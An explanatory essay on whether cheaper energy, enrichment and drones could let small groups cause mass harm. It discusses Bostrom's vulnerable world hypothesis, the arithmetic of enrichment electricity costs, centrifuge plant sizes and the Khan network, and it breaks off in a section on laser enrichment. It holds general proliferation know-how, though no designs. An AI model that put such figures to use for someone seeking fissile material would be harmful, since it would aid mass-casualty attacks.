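# Cheap electricity, manufacturing and drones: could small groups gain the power to cause mass harm?

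## What does it mean to say that destructive power is getting cheaper?

The claim that destructive power is getting cheaper comes from security studies and the philosophy of technology. Its proponents think that falling prices for energy, manufacturing, uranium enrichment and drones are letting ever smaller groups, and perhaps single individuals, kill or destroy on a scale that only states could once manage. Nuclear weapons are the usual benchmark. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States, at more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counted nine states with nuclear weapons and no non-state group in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). So the change has not yet happened with the most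 destructive weapons. The claim is about a trend, and testing it requires knowing which costs are falling and for whom.

A small group here means a non-state body of one to a few hundred people without a government's money, territory or legal cover. A state-backed group is an armed group that receives weapons, money or training from a government. Because the government has already paid much of the cost and often supplied expertise too, the destruction a state-backed group causes is poor evidence of what the same number of people could do alone. Mass harm means a single attack or campaign that kills a thousand people or more, or does comparable damage. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is well above the harm done by an ordinary shooting or bombing.

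### Cost, people and skill

The claim that destructive power is getting cheaper could mean that the minimum amount of money needed to kill a given number of people is falling. It could also mean that fewer people have to cooperate, or that they need less skill. Writers on the subject shift between these meanings, though any one of these requirements can fall while the others stay the same.

A task can become easier because it takes less money, fewer people or less skill, and these can change separately. A few decades ago, for example, photographing a house from the air meant hiring a helicopter, a pilot and a photographer. If the hire charge halved, the picture would cost less but still take two people with the same training. If the camera were mounted so that the pilot could work it from the controls, one person could do the job at the original price, but would need both sets of skills.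 If the helicopter came with an autopilot good enough for a beginner, the job would still take two people and cost the same, but flying would take less skill.

A consumer drone lowers all three at once, which is probably why people talk about the three as one thing. In *WMD in the Digital Age*, a paper on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) for the US National Defense University, Natasha Bajema (2018) explains how drones got so cheap. Phone makers needed huge numbers of tiny motion sensors (more than 2.5 billion smartphones were in use by then), so the price of the sensors dropped, and drone makers could buy the same kinds of accelerometer and gyroscope to keep an aircraft steady. Drones also require less skill, which Bajema calls "de-skilling", because the maker builds the expertise into the software and a user with little training can draw on it.

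With weapons, it matters a good deal whether an attack now takes less money, fewer people or less skill. Each additional member of a plot must be paid and might talk, lose heart or attract the police, so a weapon that needs fifty people is hard for a small group even if the parts cost very little. Some of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and can't get from written instructions. A rich group can hire specialists if it finds some who are willing to help and keep quiet. A poor group with one gifted member may have the skill but lack the money.

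Any price comparison also has to hold the number of deaths fixed. Individuals have long been able to afford weapons that can kill a few people. The price of killing three people could halve without changing the price of killing three thousand.

### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom's thought experiment about easily made nuclear weapons starts from history. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy out of nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium (uranium with at least 20 per cent uranium-235; weapons normally use about 90 per cent), and that both are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom changes that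 one fact. He supposes that anyone could have released the energy of the atom by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and asks what would have happened next.

Szilard sees the danger and tries to keep the discovery secret. He could ask other physicists to stop publishing, but few would listen unless he explained why, and explaining would spread the secret. Meanwhile, ordinary scientific progress makes the idea easier to discover, until any inventive science student could think of it.

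In Bostrom's thought experiment, Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt, as they did in real life. The real government responded by building the bomb, but the imagined one has to prevent everybody else from building it. Its first option is to ban nuclear physics outside a few guarded laboratories. It cannot explain the ban to the public without revealing the secret. It has to close university departments and push out staff and students, who wonder what the secret is, and some of them work it out. An employee might also let something slip, a spy might pass it on, or a physicist abroad might make the same discovery. Bostrom thinks the secret would get out sooner rather than later.

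The remaining option is to control the materials, but a civilisation cannot do without metal. The authorities could outlaw glass and confiscate window panes, but shards would remain everywhere, and some people would hide their batteries before the police arrived. By this point extortionists, nihilists, people with a grievance, or people curious to see what would happen have destroyed several cities. In the optimistic version, the public accepts once unthinkable measures: paid informants, constant raids on homes, continuous digital monitoring, and execution on the spot for possessing forbidden items. In the pessimistic version, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb, and the danger returns whenever people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

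"We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," Bostrom concludes. The story is not evidence about any actual technology, and he does not present it as such. It is useful because it changes only one fact of physics, and that is enough to make civilization collapse, even though the people and governments in it are no more murderous or weaker than real ones.

Bostrom also varies how easy the weapon is to make, and these variations are more relevant to real technologies than the original. In the easiest case, anybody can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a full year to make one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons. He specifies the people, the skill and the time, but not the price. He thinks civilisation might well survive this. Most cities would probably escape, though well-resourced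 terrorist organisations, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo in 1995 or al-Qaeda in 2001, would be a substantially greater threat. If the same five people could instead make a biological agent that killed billions from a single release, he would expect civilisation to end within a few years, so a weapon that does more harm per use can be harder to make and still end civilisation.

### Vulnerable worlds and friendly ones

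Bostrom calls the general idea behind the story the vulnerable world hypothesis. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (mixed or moderately harmful). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point give people capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition".

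That last phrase is Bostrom's name for the way the world is currently arranged, and he gives it three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. No reliable mechanism exists for solving problems that require states to cooperate, particularly where their vital security interests are at stake.
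3. Diverse motivations. There are many actors with a wide and recognisably human range of motives. Many are substantially self-interested, and a few, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

The remedies Bostrom considers most seriously are far stronger policing and global governance, which the economist Robin Hanson, among others, has criticised.

The third feature does most of the work where small groups are concerned. The expected number of attackers is roughly the number of people able to attack multiplied by the share of them who would. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person in ten million would destroy a city given an easy way to do it. If a thousand specialists have the ability, the expected number of attackers is one ten-thousandth, so in all likelihood there are none. If a billion people have it, the expected number is a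 hundred. No one in this example has become more violent. (The sum does assume that willingness is as common among the able as among everyone else, which is doubtful.)

Bostrom defines "devastation" as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts for over a decade. With today's population, 15 per cent is more than 1.2 billion people, about a million times the threshold for mass harm. So small groups could gain the power to kill thousands without the vulnerable world hypothesis being true. The hypothesis could also be true for reasons unrelated to small groups, since Bostrom's other routes to devastation include states with a strong incentive to strike first, millions of slightly harmful acts that add up, and accidents. People who cite his paper to support worries about drones or home workshops sometimes miss how different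 the two claims are.

Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable "to be at all confident" that it is false. Nielsen likes this approach and proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis: it is extremely unlikely that humanity will acquire capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the semi-anarchic condition continues. He chose this over the plain negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, which is a weak claim. Someone who thought that new technology would bring a 40 per cent chance of devastation would have to accept the negation, since 40 per cent is not "extremely likely", but would probably not call the world friendly. Nielsen prefers a position worth holding in its own right, with a continuum of views between it and Bostrom's. He also writes of civilisation being "extinguished", where Bostrom only needs it devastated, so a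 disaster that killed two billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be compatible with Nielsen's friendly world.

Our survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a vulnerable world can seem safe until the dangerous invention arrives. Nielsen imagines a planet where the air smothers ordinary flames and the sand is a metal that can burn. Its inhabitants have never seen fire and would find the idea absurd until their chemistry was good enough for someone to set the whole surface alight. He also rejects the argument that anything so dangerous would already have happened by chance. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter arise by chance, whereas a person who understands the subject can look for the dangerous ones. Even experts can misjudge what is possible. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons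 well, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off.

This is an argument against being sure that the world isn't vulnerable, but it doesn't show that it is. It applies mainly to discoveries nobody has made. Enrichment plants, electric motors and machine tools are familiar technologies with known costs, so there is far less need to reason from ignorance about them.

### From Joy to Amodei

The best-known early statement of the worry is *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, who co-founded the computer company Sun Microsystems and was its chief scientist at the time. Joy wrote that twentieth-century nuclear weapons required rare raw materials and closely guarded information, while chemical and biological weapons tended to require large-scale activity. He thought the dangerous technologies of the twenty-first century, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics,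 would need neither large facilities nor rare materials: "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and feared "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals".

But Joy's argument applies poorly to cheap energy, enrichment and drones, because he was worried about self-replication. He pointed out that one self-copying robot can become many, while a bomb goes off only once. Today's drones and centrifuges do not copy themselves, so a group that wants a thousand has to buy or build a thousand. Joy also used nuclear weapons as a contrasting case, because extreme individuals could not get them, "at least for a time". The claim that cheap power or cheap enrichment will put the bomb within a small group's reach therefore extends his thesis to a case he treated as an exception.

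The political scientist Daniel Deudney called this condition "omniviolence" in his 2010 book chapter *Omniviolence, Arms Control, and Limited Government*. Phil Torres, who writes on global catastrophic risks, brought the word to a wider audience in Nautilus' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019). He tied it to the ratio of killers to killed, which he says is falling, meaning that it takes fewer people to kill each victim. The ratio depends on who is counted as a killer. For Hiroshima, it is tiny if only the aircrew that dropped the bomb is counted, but much larger if the people who spent $20 billion making the bomb are included. Counting only those who carry out the attack makes almost any advanced weapon look like the work of a few people. For a small group, the relevant count is everyone who must knowingly take part, which excludes suppliers who sell the group ready-made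 goods without knowing what they are for.

Deudney's own concern is broader and largely about states. In the interview *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, Deudney (2016) described "the extreme diffusion of violence capabilities" and a shift from an age of "violence poverty" to one rich in violence. He added that it is becoming easier for actors to destroy one another, while conquest remains much harder. Technology could therefore spread the ability to wreck a city without spreading the ability to rule one.

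The most prominent recent version of this argument is *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei uses Joy's phrase "surprising and terrible empowerment" as a heading. He argues that mass destruction requires both motive and ability, and that AI could give the ability to people who have only the motive. His main fear is biological weapons.

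These writers are discussing different quantities. Joy expected that attackers would no longer need the facilities and materials, the killer-to-killed ratio compares numbers of people, and Amodei is mostly worried about the skill required. Evidence that one of these is changing is not necessarily evidence that the others are.

### The four links

In "easy nukes" the ingredients practically are the weapon: whoever has glass, metal and a battery has a bomb. With real technologies there is some distance between a cheaper ingredient and a thousand deaths, and for the claim to hold, four things have to happen in turn:

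1. The inputs get cheaper.
2. A usable weapon gets cheaper as a result.
3. Someone willing to use it for mass harm obtains it.
4. Defence fails.

Cheaper inputs are usually the easiest part to show because they have market prices. The phone sensors in drones are a clear example, and the economist Tyler Cowen's worry about cheap energy also starts with a cheaper input.

How much cheaper a weapon becomes when one input gets cheaper depends on what else goes into it. If an input makes up 5 per cent of the total cost, making it free cuts the total by only 5 per cent, unless the low price opens up a quite different way of making the weapon, which does happen. If the main obstacle is a controlled material or a skill that takes years to acquire, cheaper inputs may hardly matter. Although Bajema was writing to warn policymakers about emerging technologies, she conceded in 2018 that there were "currently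 few direct links" between them and weapons of mass destruction.

Then somebody has to want the weapon, intend to use it for killing on this scale, and get hold of it without being stopped. Multiplying the share of people who are able to do this by the share who are willing gives an estimate of the share who are both, but that estimate is too high because various factors make the two groups overlap less than chance would suggest.

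Defence includes shooting a weapon down, police work that uncovers the plot beforehand, and anything that protects people or limits the damage afterwards. It can get cheaper too, often because it relies on the same inputs as the weapons. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a period of vulnerability ends once a new technology makes it reasonably affordable to keep the damage within bounds.

Since all four have to hold, doubts about them compound. If each had an even chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen. Weapons that really have become cheap are still a concern, because they tend to stay cheap for everyone, and each new group that wants one gives the defences another chance to fail. If the chance of a successful attack were one in a hundred each year, the chance of at least one over a century would be about 63 per cent.

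## How much does the price of electricity matter for making nuclear weapons?

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks very cheap energy could bring down civilisation. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he worried that energy would become "too cheap" and let people destroy things easily at very low cost. He wasn't sure what the world would look like if destroying a city with a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. He said it "might be more stable than we think", but he could readily imagine it falling apart. He thinks the risk that everyone dies is quite low, but that a retreat to something like the medieval Balkans, with a much smaller population, is quite likely and probably the default. He also thinks cheap energy would be very hard to control. He says the best strategy so far has been for relatively benevolent countries to become dominant, though this may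 not work forever.

Cowen had used the same price four years earlier, in Patel's interview *Tyler Cowen – The Great Reset* (2020), when Patel asked why he had half-jokingly given humanity only another 800 years or so. Cowen said that the chance of a major war is small in any one year but that one will happen eventually, and he asked how things would go once a nuclear weapon cost $50,000. Patel replied with an argument he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch, that free and open societies innovate faster than closed ones, which puts the enemies of civilisation at a disadvantage. On this argument, open societies will find ways to stop those enemies before they find a way to kill everybody. Cowen said this might be true, but that destroying costs so much less than building.

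Deutsch's argument, at least as Patel put it, is about who invents things first, but a small group can buy what an open society has already invented, such as consumer drones. Even if the defenders are more inventive, their defence has to be ready before the weapon gets cheap, and in place wherever somebody might attack.

Cowen's answer also has a gap. Burning down a house has always been cheaper than building one, but most houses are not burned down. The relevant comparison is between what an attacker must spend and risk, including getting caught, and what it takes to prevent the attack. The cost of rebuilding only indicates how bad a successful attack would be. Cowen also named the people he thought most likely to end civilisation: "some wacky general", an insane president, or someone who wrongly believes that missiles are on their way. These dangers all come from states that already have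 the bomb, so they don't depend on nuclear weapons getting cheaper.

In Conversations with Tyler's *Michael Nielsen on Collaboration, Quantum Computing, and Civilization's Fragility* (2024), Cowen also asked Nielsen about the cost of a weapon that would leave a mid-sized city uninhabitable for at least a few decades. Cowen suggested that the world might be fairly safe if the weapon cost $10 billion, but that at $50,000 "we're done for". Nielsen answered that expertise matters as well as cost, and that he was more concerned about biosafety and computer security. He also pointed to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its many controls on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that sustains the chain reaction. Cowen expected those controls to fail once the cost was low. Nielsen agreed that they would fail eventually, "but that's many decades away".

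Neither of them explained what would bring the price down that far. Cowen suggests that cheap energy could, and this is fairly easy to test with arithmetic.

### What a kiloton costs

A kiloton, roughly the energy of a thousand tonnes of TNT, is a little over 4 trillion joules, or about 1.16 million kilowatt-hours. At a wholesale price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs $58,000, or "on the order of $50,000", as Nielsen puts it. (The match with Cowen's figure seems to be a coincidence.) Nielsen compares this with the B83, an American bomb with a yield of up to 1.2 megatons, which cost about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 dollars, including research, development and testing. That is about a sixth of his figure for grid electricity.

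The energy a nuclear weapon releases has been stored in uranium nuclei since before the Earth formed, so the maker doesn't have to supply it. The maker pays to collect the right atoms and set them off. The price of electricity therefore doesn't directly affect the cost of the explosive energy.

Cowen's worry would be much better founded for a weapon that worked like a battery and had to be charged with purchased energy before use. At Nielsen's rate, the electricity for a 15-kiloton explosion would cost at least $750,000, or $75,000 if power became ten times cheaper. An antimatter weapon would work this way. Nielsen lists finding an easy way to produce antimatter among the horrifying puzzles that tempt scientists, but nobody has found one.

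The $8,000 figure is uncertain. Nielsen based it on Brookings' *What Nuclear Weapons Delivery Systems Really Cost* (1998), which gives $4.9 million in 1996 dollars as a rough Cold War average for three types of gravity bomb, including the B83. The actual prices are classified. Other bombs cost far more. The Federation of American Scientists estimated $28 million each for the B61-12, a refurbished version of an older bomb, assuming the United States would make around 400. But Nielsen's conclusion doesn't depend on the bomb's energy being cheaper than grid electricity. It would hold even if the bomb cost a hundred times as much, because the extra money would still not be spent on energy.

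The low figure also makes nuclear weapons look cheap, but they are cheap only for a country that has already built the industry to make them. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the average for the project's first four devices at $5 billion each in 1996 dollars, about a thousand times the Cold War average. The real gap is somewhat smaller, because the Cold War figure leaves out construction and personnel. In 1950 Senator Brien McMahon, who wanted more money for atomic weapons, argued that atomic firepower was "hundreds of times cheaper, dollar for dollar, than conventional explosives", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. He was discussing how a country that already had nuclear weapons should spend more money, so his comparison doesn't apply to a small group, which would have to pay for its first bomb.

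### The electricity bill for a bomb's worth of uranium

Electricity matters for enrichment. *Fissile Materials Basics*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons. Natural uranium is 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. The two are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by a difference in mass of little more than 1 per cent.

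The separative work unit (SWU) is the standard measure of how much sorting it takes to enrich uranium. The Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant* compares an enrichment plant to a pump of fixed power, which can raise a lot of water a short way uphill or a little water much further. A plant can likewise enrich a large amount of uranium slightly, for reactor fuel, or a small amount highly, for a bomb.

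Although it sounds like one, the SWU is not a unit of energy. As the physicist John Holdren explains in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026), the number of SWU in a job depends only on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the raw material, the product and the waste. It is the same whatever machine does the sorting. The electricity that each SWU takes, on the other hand, depends very much on the machine. The bill is therefore a product of three numbers:

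electricity bill = SWU needed × kilowatt-hours per SWU × price per kilowatt-hour

The obvious amount of uranium to consider is the "significant quantity" that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to plan its inspections of nuclear facilities. The agency defines this as the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded" (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, 2025). For highly enriched uranium, it is the amount that contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. This allows for losses during manufacture, so it isn't the minimum that a bomb needs. By Holdren's figures for weapons-grade uranium, producing a significant quantity from natural uranium takes about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). A large power reactor needs about 27 times as much separative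 work every year.

Enrichment now takes far less electricity per SWU than it once did. Gaseous diffusion, the older commercial process, takes about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, according to *Uranium Enrichment*, a guide from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Centrifuges, which do all of today's commercial enrichment, take 40 to 50 according to the guide, while Holdren gives 100 to 150 for modern centrifuges. The two figures may cover different parts of a plant's consumption, but the difference doesn't matter much. Holdren puts the average price of electricity for American industry at about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

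| Process | kWh per SWU | Electricity for one significant quantity | Bill at 10 cents per kWh | Bill at 1 cent per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | 2,500 | 13.5 million kWh | $1,350,000 | $135,000 |
| Centrifuges (Holdren, upper figure) | 150 | 810,000 kWh | $81,000 | $8,100 |
| Centrifuges (World Nuclear Association, upper figure) | 50 | 270,000 kWh | $27,000 | $2,700 |

Enriching the uranium for a bomb by gaseous diffusion takes electricity equivalent to nearly 12 kilotons of TNT, about as much energy as a simple fission bomb releases. Centrifuges could use as little as a quarter of a kiloton.

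The electricity bill for diffusion is about one part in 15,000 of the Manhattan Project's $20 billion cost, and even the higher figure for centrifuges is about one part in 250,000. This comparison is a bit unfair, since the project paid for discoveries that later programmes got for free. If a later programme needed only $100 million (an illustrative figure, not an estimate), electricity for one significant quantity would be 1.35 per cent of the total with diffusion and less than 0.1 per cent with centrifuges. Cutting the price of electricity by 90 per cent would save the diffusion programme about $1.2 million and the centrifuge programme $73,000 at most. Savings of this size seem very unlikely to determine whether a group could afford the programme.

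The World Nuclear Association's statement that enrichment costs are "substantially related to electrical energy used" is right for diffusion but much less true of centrifuges. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for diffusion would cost $250 per SWU, more than twice the average price of enrichment in 2023, which Citizendium's *Separative Work Units (SWUs)* gives as about $107. Electricity for centrifuges costs $5 to $15 per SWU, or roughly 5 to 14 per cent of that price. Most of the remainder presumably pays for building, financing and running the plant. The association calls enrichment "capital intensive", and a plant that the French company Areva planned for Idaho but never built was to cost $2 billion.

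Replacing diffusion with centrifuges cut the electricity needed per SWU by a factor of about 50, which lowered the power bill as much as a 98 per cent fall in the price of electricity would have. That is a bigger change than the tenfold fall in the table, yet no non-state group has built a bomb. If centrifuges have made it easier for states to get nuclear weapons, that is probably more because they work economically in smaller plants than because they lower the power bill.

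The market price of enrichment has also fallen by more than free electricity could lower it. It fell from $160 per SWU in 2010 to $60 in March 2016, as demand dropped after the Fukushima accident and enrichment plants kept running. That $100 drop is at least six times the cost of the electricity a centrifuge uses per SWU. No new nuclear-armed state emerged as a result. This is only weak evidence, though, because the companies sell enrichment to electricity utilities under international controls, and a lower price doesn't help a buyer they would refuse.

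The price of electricity would matter a great deal if Cowen's figure of $50,000 for a weapon were taken literally. An electricity bill of $81,000 would exceed that budget, and even one of $27,000 would take up more than half of it. A $50,000 uranium bomb therefore probably does require cheaper power or still more efficient machines. But the plant, the staff and everything else in the programme would also have to cost almost nothing. As long as those other costs run to millions of dollars, the price of electricity hardly affects the total.

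### Indirect routes

Cheap power might also help a weapons programme outside the enrichment plant. For example, it would lower the cost of the metals, chemicals, machinery and transport that the programme needs, because all of these take energy. Even so, the immediate saving could be no larger than energy's share of the programme's total cost.

Over a long period, abundant energy could affect incomes more than prices. It would help to make people richer, so more groups could afford a weapon whose price had not changed. If incomes grew by 2 per cent a year for two centuries, they would rise about 50-fold, and $100 million would be as easy to raise as $2 million is now. This effect matters much more over Cowen's horizon of several hundred years than over the next few decades. However, specialists' pay tends to rise with everyone else's, so the skilled labour in a programme would not become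 much more affordable, and the governments trying to stop it would also be richer. The direction of the effect is hardly in doubt, but its size over any useful period is guesswork.

Cheap electricity could also matter indirectly, because a large electrical load might no longer stand out. Such a load did stand out during the Second World War. The American Physical Society's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* gives the full capacity of the enrichment complex at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as 310 megawatts. That was about an eighth of the generating capacity of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the region's public utility, in August 1945. Most of the electricity went to machines that separated uranium with magnets, a method that used even more electricity than diffusion. A load like that would attract less attention in a country with far more generating capacity and many other large users.

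There is little evidence for this second route. It is inferred from the power demand of known plants, not from how inspectors have caught or missed secret ones. It also matters little for centrifuges. By Holdren's figures, the centrifuges that supply a large power reactor draw 1.67 to 2.5 megawatts on average, less than a hundredth of Oak Ridge's capacity, so their electricity use was never likely to reveal them. Cheap and plentiful power would make the most difference to somebody using one of the old methods that need a lot of electricity, but they would still have to build the rest of the plant and keep it secret.

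## Could uranium enrichment come within reach of a small group?

A group with free electricity would still need an enrichment plant, people who could run it, uranium to put through it, and a place to house the operation for several years. Enrichment plants are far smaller than they were in the 1940s, and lasers may shrink them further, but the other requirements have changed much less.

### From ore to weapon

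Natural uranium can't explode, because the uranium-238 that makes up almost all of it absorbs neutrons that would otherwise keep the chain reaction going. The physicist Frank von Hippel explains in *The Uncertain Future of Nuclear Energy* (2010) that some reactors can still run on it because they slow the neutrons down, which makes uranium-235 much more likely to capture them. The resulting chain reaction can produce steady heat but is far too slow for a bomb. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, which can't explode in any quantity either.

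A weapons programme that starts from ore must obtain uranium, convert it into a gas, enrich it, and make a weapon. Getting the uranium is the easiest of these steps. About three and a half tonnes of natural uranium contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the IAEA's significant quantity, but a real plant needs more because it leaves some uranium-235 in the waste. *Game Changers from Nuclear Technology* puts world use at around 65,000 tonnes a year, so a bomb takes a tiny share of the supply. A government with its own deposits can open a mine. A small group would have to buy from licensed sellers whose exports governments track, or steal several tonnes without being noticed.

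Next, a chemical plant turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound that easily becomes a gas. Centrifuges and the leading laser process need uranium in this form. Only a few companies do this conversion commercially, and they would question an unfamiliar customer closely. A group that wanted its own plant would need experienced chemical engineers and an industrial site, and a leak could injure the staff and alert the authorities.

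Enrichment comes next and has usually been the longest and most expensive stage. Governments have tended to learn of secret enrichment programmes more from people, including informants and suppliers, than from anything visible at the site.

Finally, the group would have to turn the gas into metal and the metal into a weapon. In national programmes, government laboratories have done this with specialists from several fields. Nobody knows what it would cost a group working in hiding, since no such group is known to have done it. Experts disagree about this stage more than any other. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, the group of arms-control experts that produced von Hippel's report, describes the simplest kind of bomb as "potentially within the capabilities of terrorist groups". That judgement assumes the terrorists already have the highly enriched uranium.

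A state can also work on all of these stages at once, with different people at different sites. A group of thirty would have to work through them one at a time with the same few people, and stay hidden throughout.

### How far the plants have shrunk

K-25, the gaseous diffusion plant that the Manhattan Project built at Oak Ridge, covered 44 acres and employed 12,000 people. In a 2025 lecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Scott Kemp said that K-25 could make enough uranium for 20 weapons a year, and that roughly 2,500 modern centrifuges could do the same in a space about the size of a high-school gymnasium. That is less than 1/75 of the floor area. Kemp says such a plant might use no more electricity than an office building of the same size, though Holdren's figures for centrifuges imply considerably more.

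The comparison assumes good centrifuges. A new programme's first machines do much less work each, so it needs more of them for the same output. Even so, a weapons programme can be tiny by commercial standards. A. Q. Khan, the central figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme, built a plant with 3,000 centrifuges that was less than a hundredth of the size of today's commercial plants, according to Physics Today's *APS questions new uranium enrichment technology* (2012). Von Hippel points out that Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan have all shown that a country can afford a small centrifuge plant.

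The best evidence that a small group could develop a centrifuge comes from Australia. Its programme never employed more than six people. They were general engineers with no experience of enrichment or turbomachinery, and they had a working machine in about six years. By Kemp's account, the programme was the slowest on record; the average for all the national programmes he lists was about two years. He compares the engineering to three or four doctoral dissertations.

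A small group could have six people, so headcount alone doesn't rule one out at this stage. But the Australians had government backing, so they could work openly and buy what they needed without risking arrest. Kemp also says his figures cover only research and development, up to the point where a country is ready to build a plant. The country would still have to produce the machines in quantity, keep them running together, and complete all the other stages.

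Centrifuges are hard to keep running. Kemp says Japan built a large centrifuge capacity and almost all of it eventually broke because its engineers kept repeating a mistake. Brazil has had the same trouble. A bomb programme could tolerate more breakdowns than a fuel company, since it needs much less output and doesn't have to make a profit. Still, Japan had this trouble despite being one of the world's best manufacturing countries and having decades to practise. The obstacle here does seem to have been tacit knowledge, which would presumably be at least as much of an obstacle for a group that couldn't ask anyone for help.

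Marvel and May, writing before most of the recent progress with lasers, concluded that enrichment was available only on large scales and that its spread therefore required "active involvement at the state level". Their claim about scale looks dated given Kemp's gymnasium example, but the need for state involvement has held up, and the history of the countries that took this route suggests why.

### What national programmes needed

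| Country | Enrichment work began | Help from abroad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Mid-1970s | Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, equipment from Western companies, reportedly a weapon design from China | Weapons-grade uranium in the 1980s, first tests in 1998 |
| North Korea | About 1984 | Centrifuges and designs from the Khan network | Showed a plant to American visitors in 2010; had already tested a plutonium bomb in 2006 |
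| Iran | 1985 | Designs and parts from the Khan network | No bomb as of January 2026 |
| Libya | 1980s | Much of a complete plant, and weapon drawings, from the Khan network | Gave up in 2003 without a bomb |

All four had help, and all took far longer than two years. The dates probably overstate the technical difficulty, because governments don't always go as fast as they can. Libya worked at what Kemp calls "a very low cadence", and Iran had political reasons to stop short of a weapon. But the dates do show how long these governments had to keep paying for and protecting a programme.

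Budgets are the worst-documented part of past enrichment programmes. Libya's is the most useful because it bought so much of its programme from a single supplier, the Khan network, which it is usually estimated to have paid $100 million or more. Iraq spent billions of dollars and employed thousands of people trying several enrichment methods at once before the 1991 Gulf War but, like Libya, did not produce a bomb.

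These programmes stayed hidden for years. Kemp says foreign intelligence agencies took about six years to learn of Iran's centrifuge programme and 16 to learn of Libya's, and that North Korea's came to light after 26 years only because the government revealed it. His dates are much more convincing than the claim in Energy for Growth Hub's *Dispelling Overblown Security Risks of Nuclear Exports* (2026), a memo in favour of exporting reactors to developing countries, that Iran's and North Korea's violations "were immediately caught". However, these governments were hiding programmes on their own territory, where they controlled the police, the borders and the inspectors' visas. A group hiding from its own government would have none of these advantages.

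The Khan network is the main case of enrichment technology spreading outside state control, so it is the best historical test of whether a group could buy what it can't build. Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the early 1970s for a Dutch contractor to Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of the companies that made the parts. The government gave him a site, money and army engineers. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya through traders and workshops in several countries, including a trading company in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya renounced its programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later.

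Khan's network grew out of a state programme, and all of its known customers were governments. His designs, spare equipment and protection came from his official position, and how much Pakistan's leaders knew remains disputed. The network is still alarming because it had few members and made its own sales, and a private supplier like that could also sell to a rich terrorist group.

Libya's program also shows that the hardware was of little use without skill. Libya had oil money, a large territory, designs, weapon drawings and thousands of parts, but much of the equipment was still in boxes when it gave up the program. The network could supply parts, but not the years of practice that Pakistan's engineers had. A small group with $100 million would have been worse off than Libya in nearly every way, except perhaps determination.

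Expertise could leak to terrorists, though. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan. According to George Tenet, then head of the CIA, bin Laden was told that the hardest part of making a bomb would be getting the nuclear material. A year or two of such conversations might have helped a group that had got the material some other way, but they would not have given al-Qaeda an enrichment plant.

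### The dispute over laser enrichment

Laser enrichment uses finely tuned light to affect uranium-235 slightly more than uranium-238, so that equipment can separate the two. The leading version is SILEX (Separation of Isotopes by Laser Excitation), an Australian invention that the American company Global Laser Enrichment is trying to commercialise.

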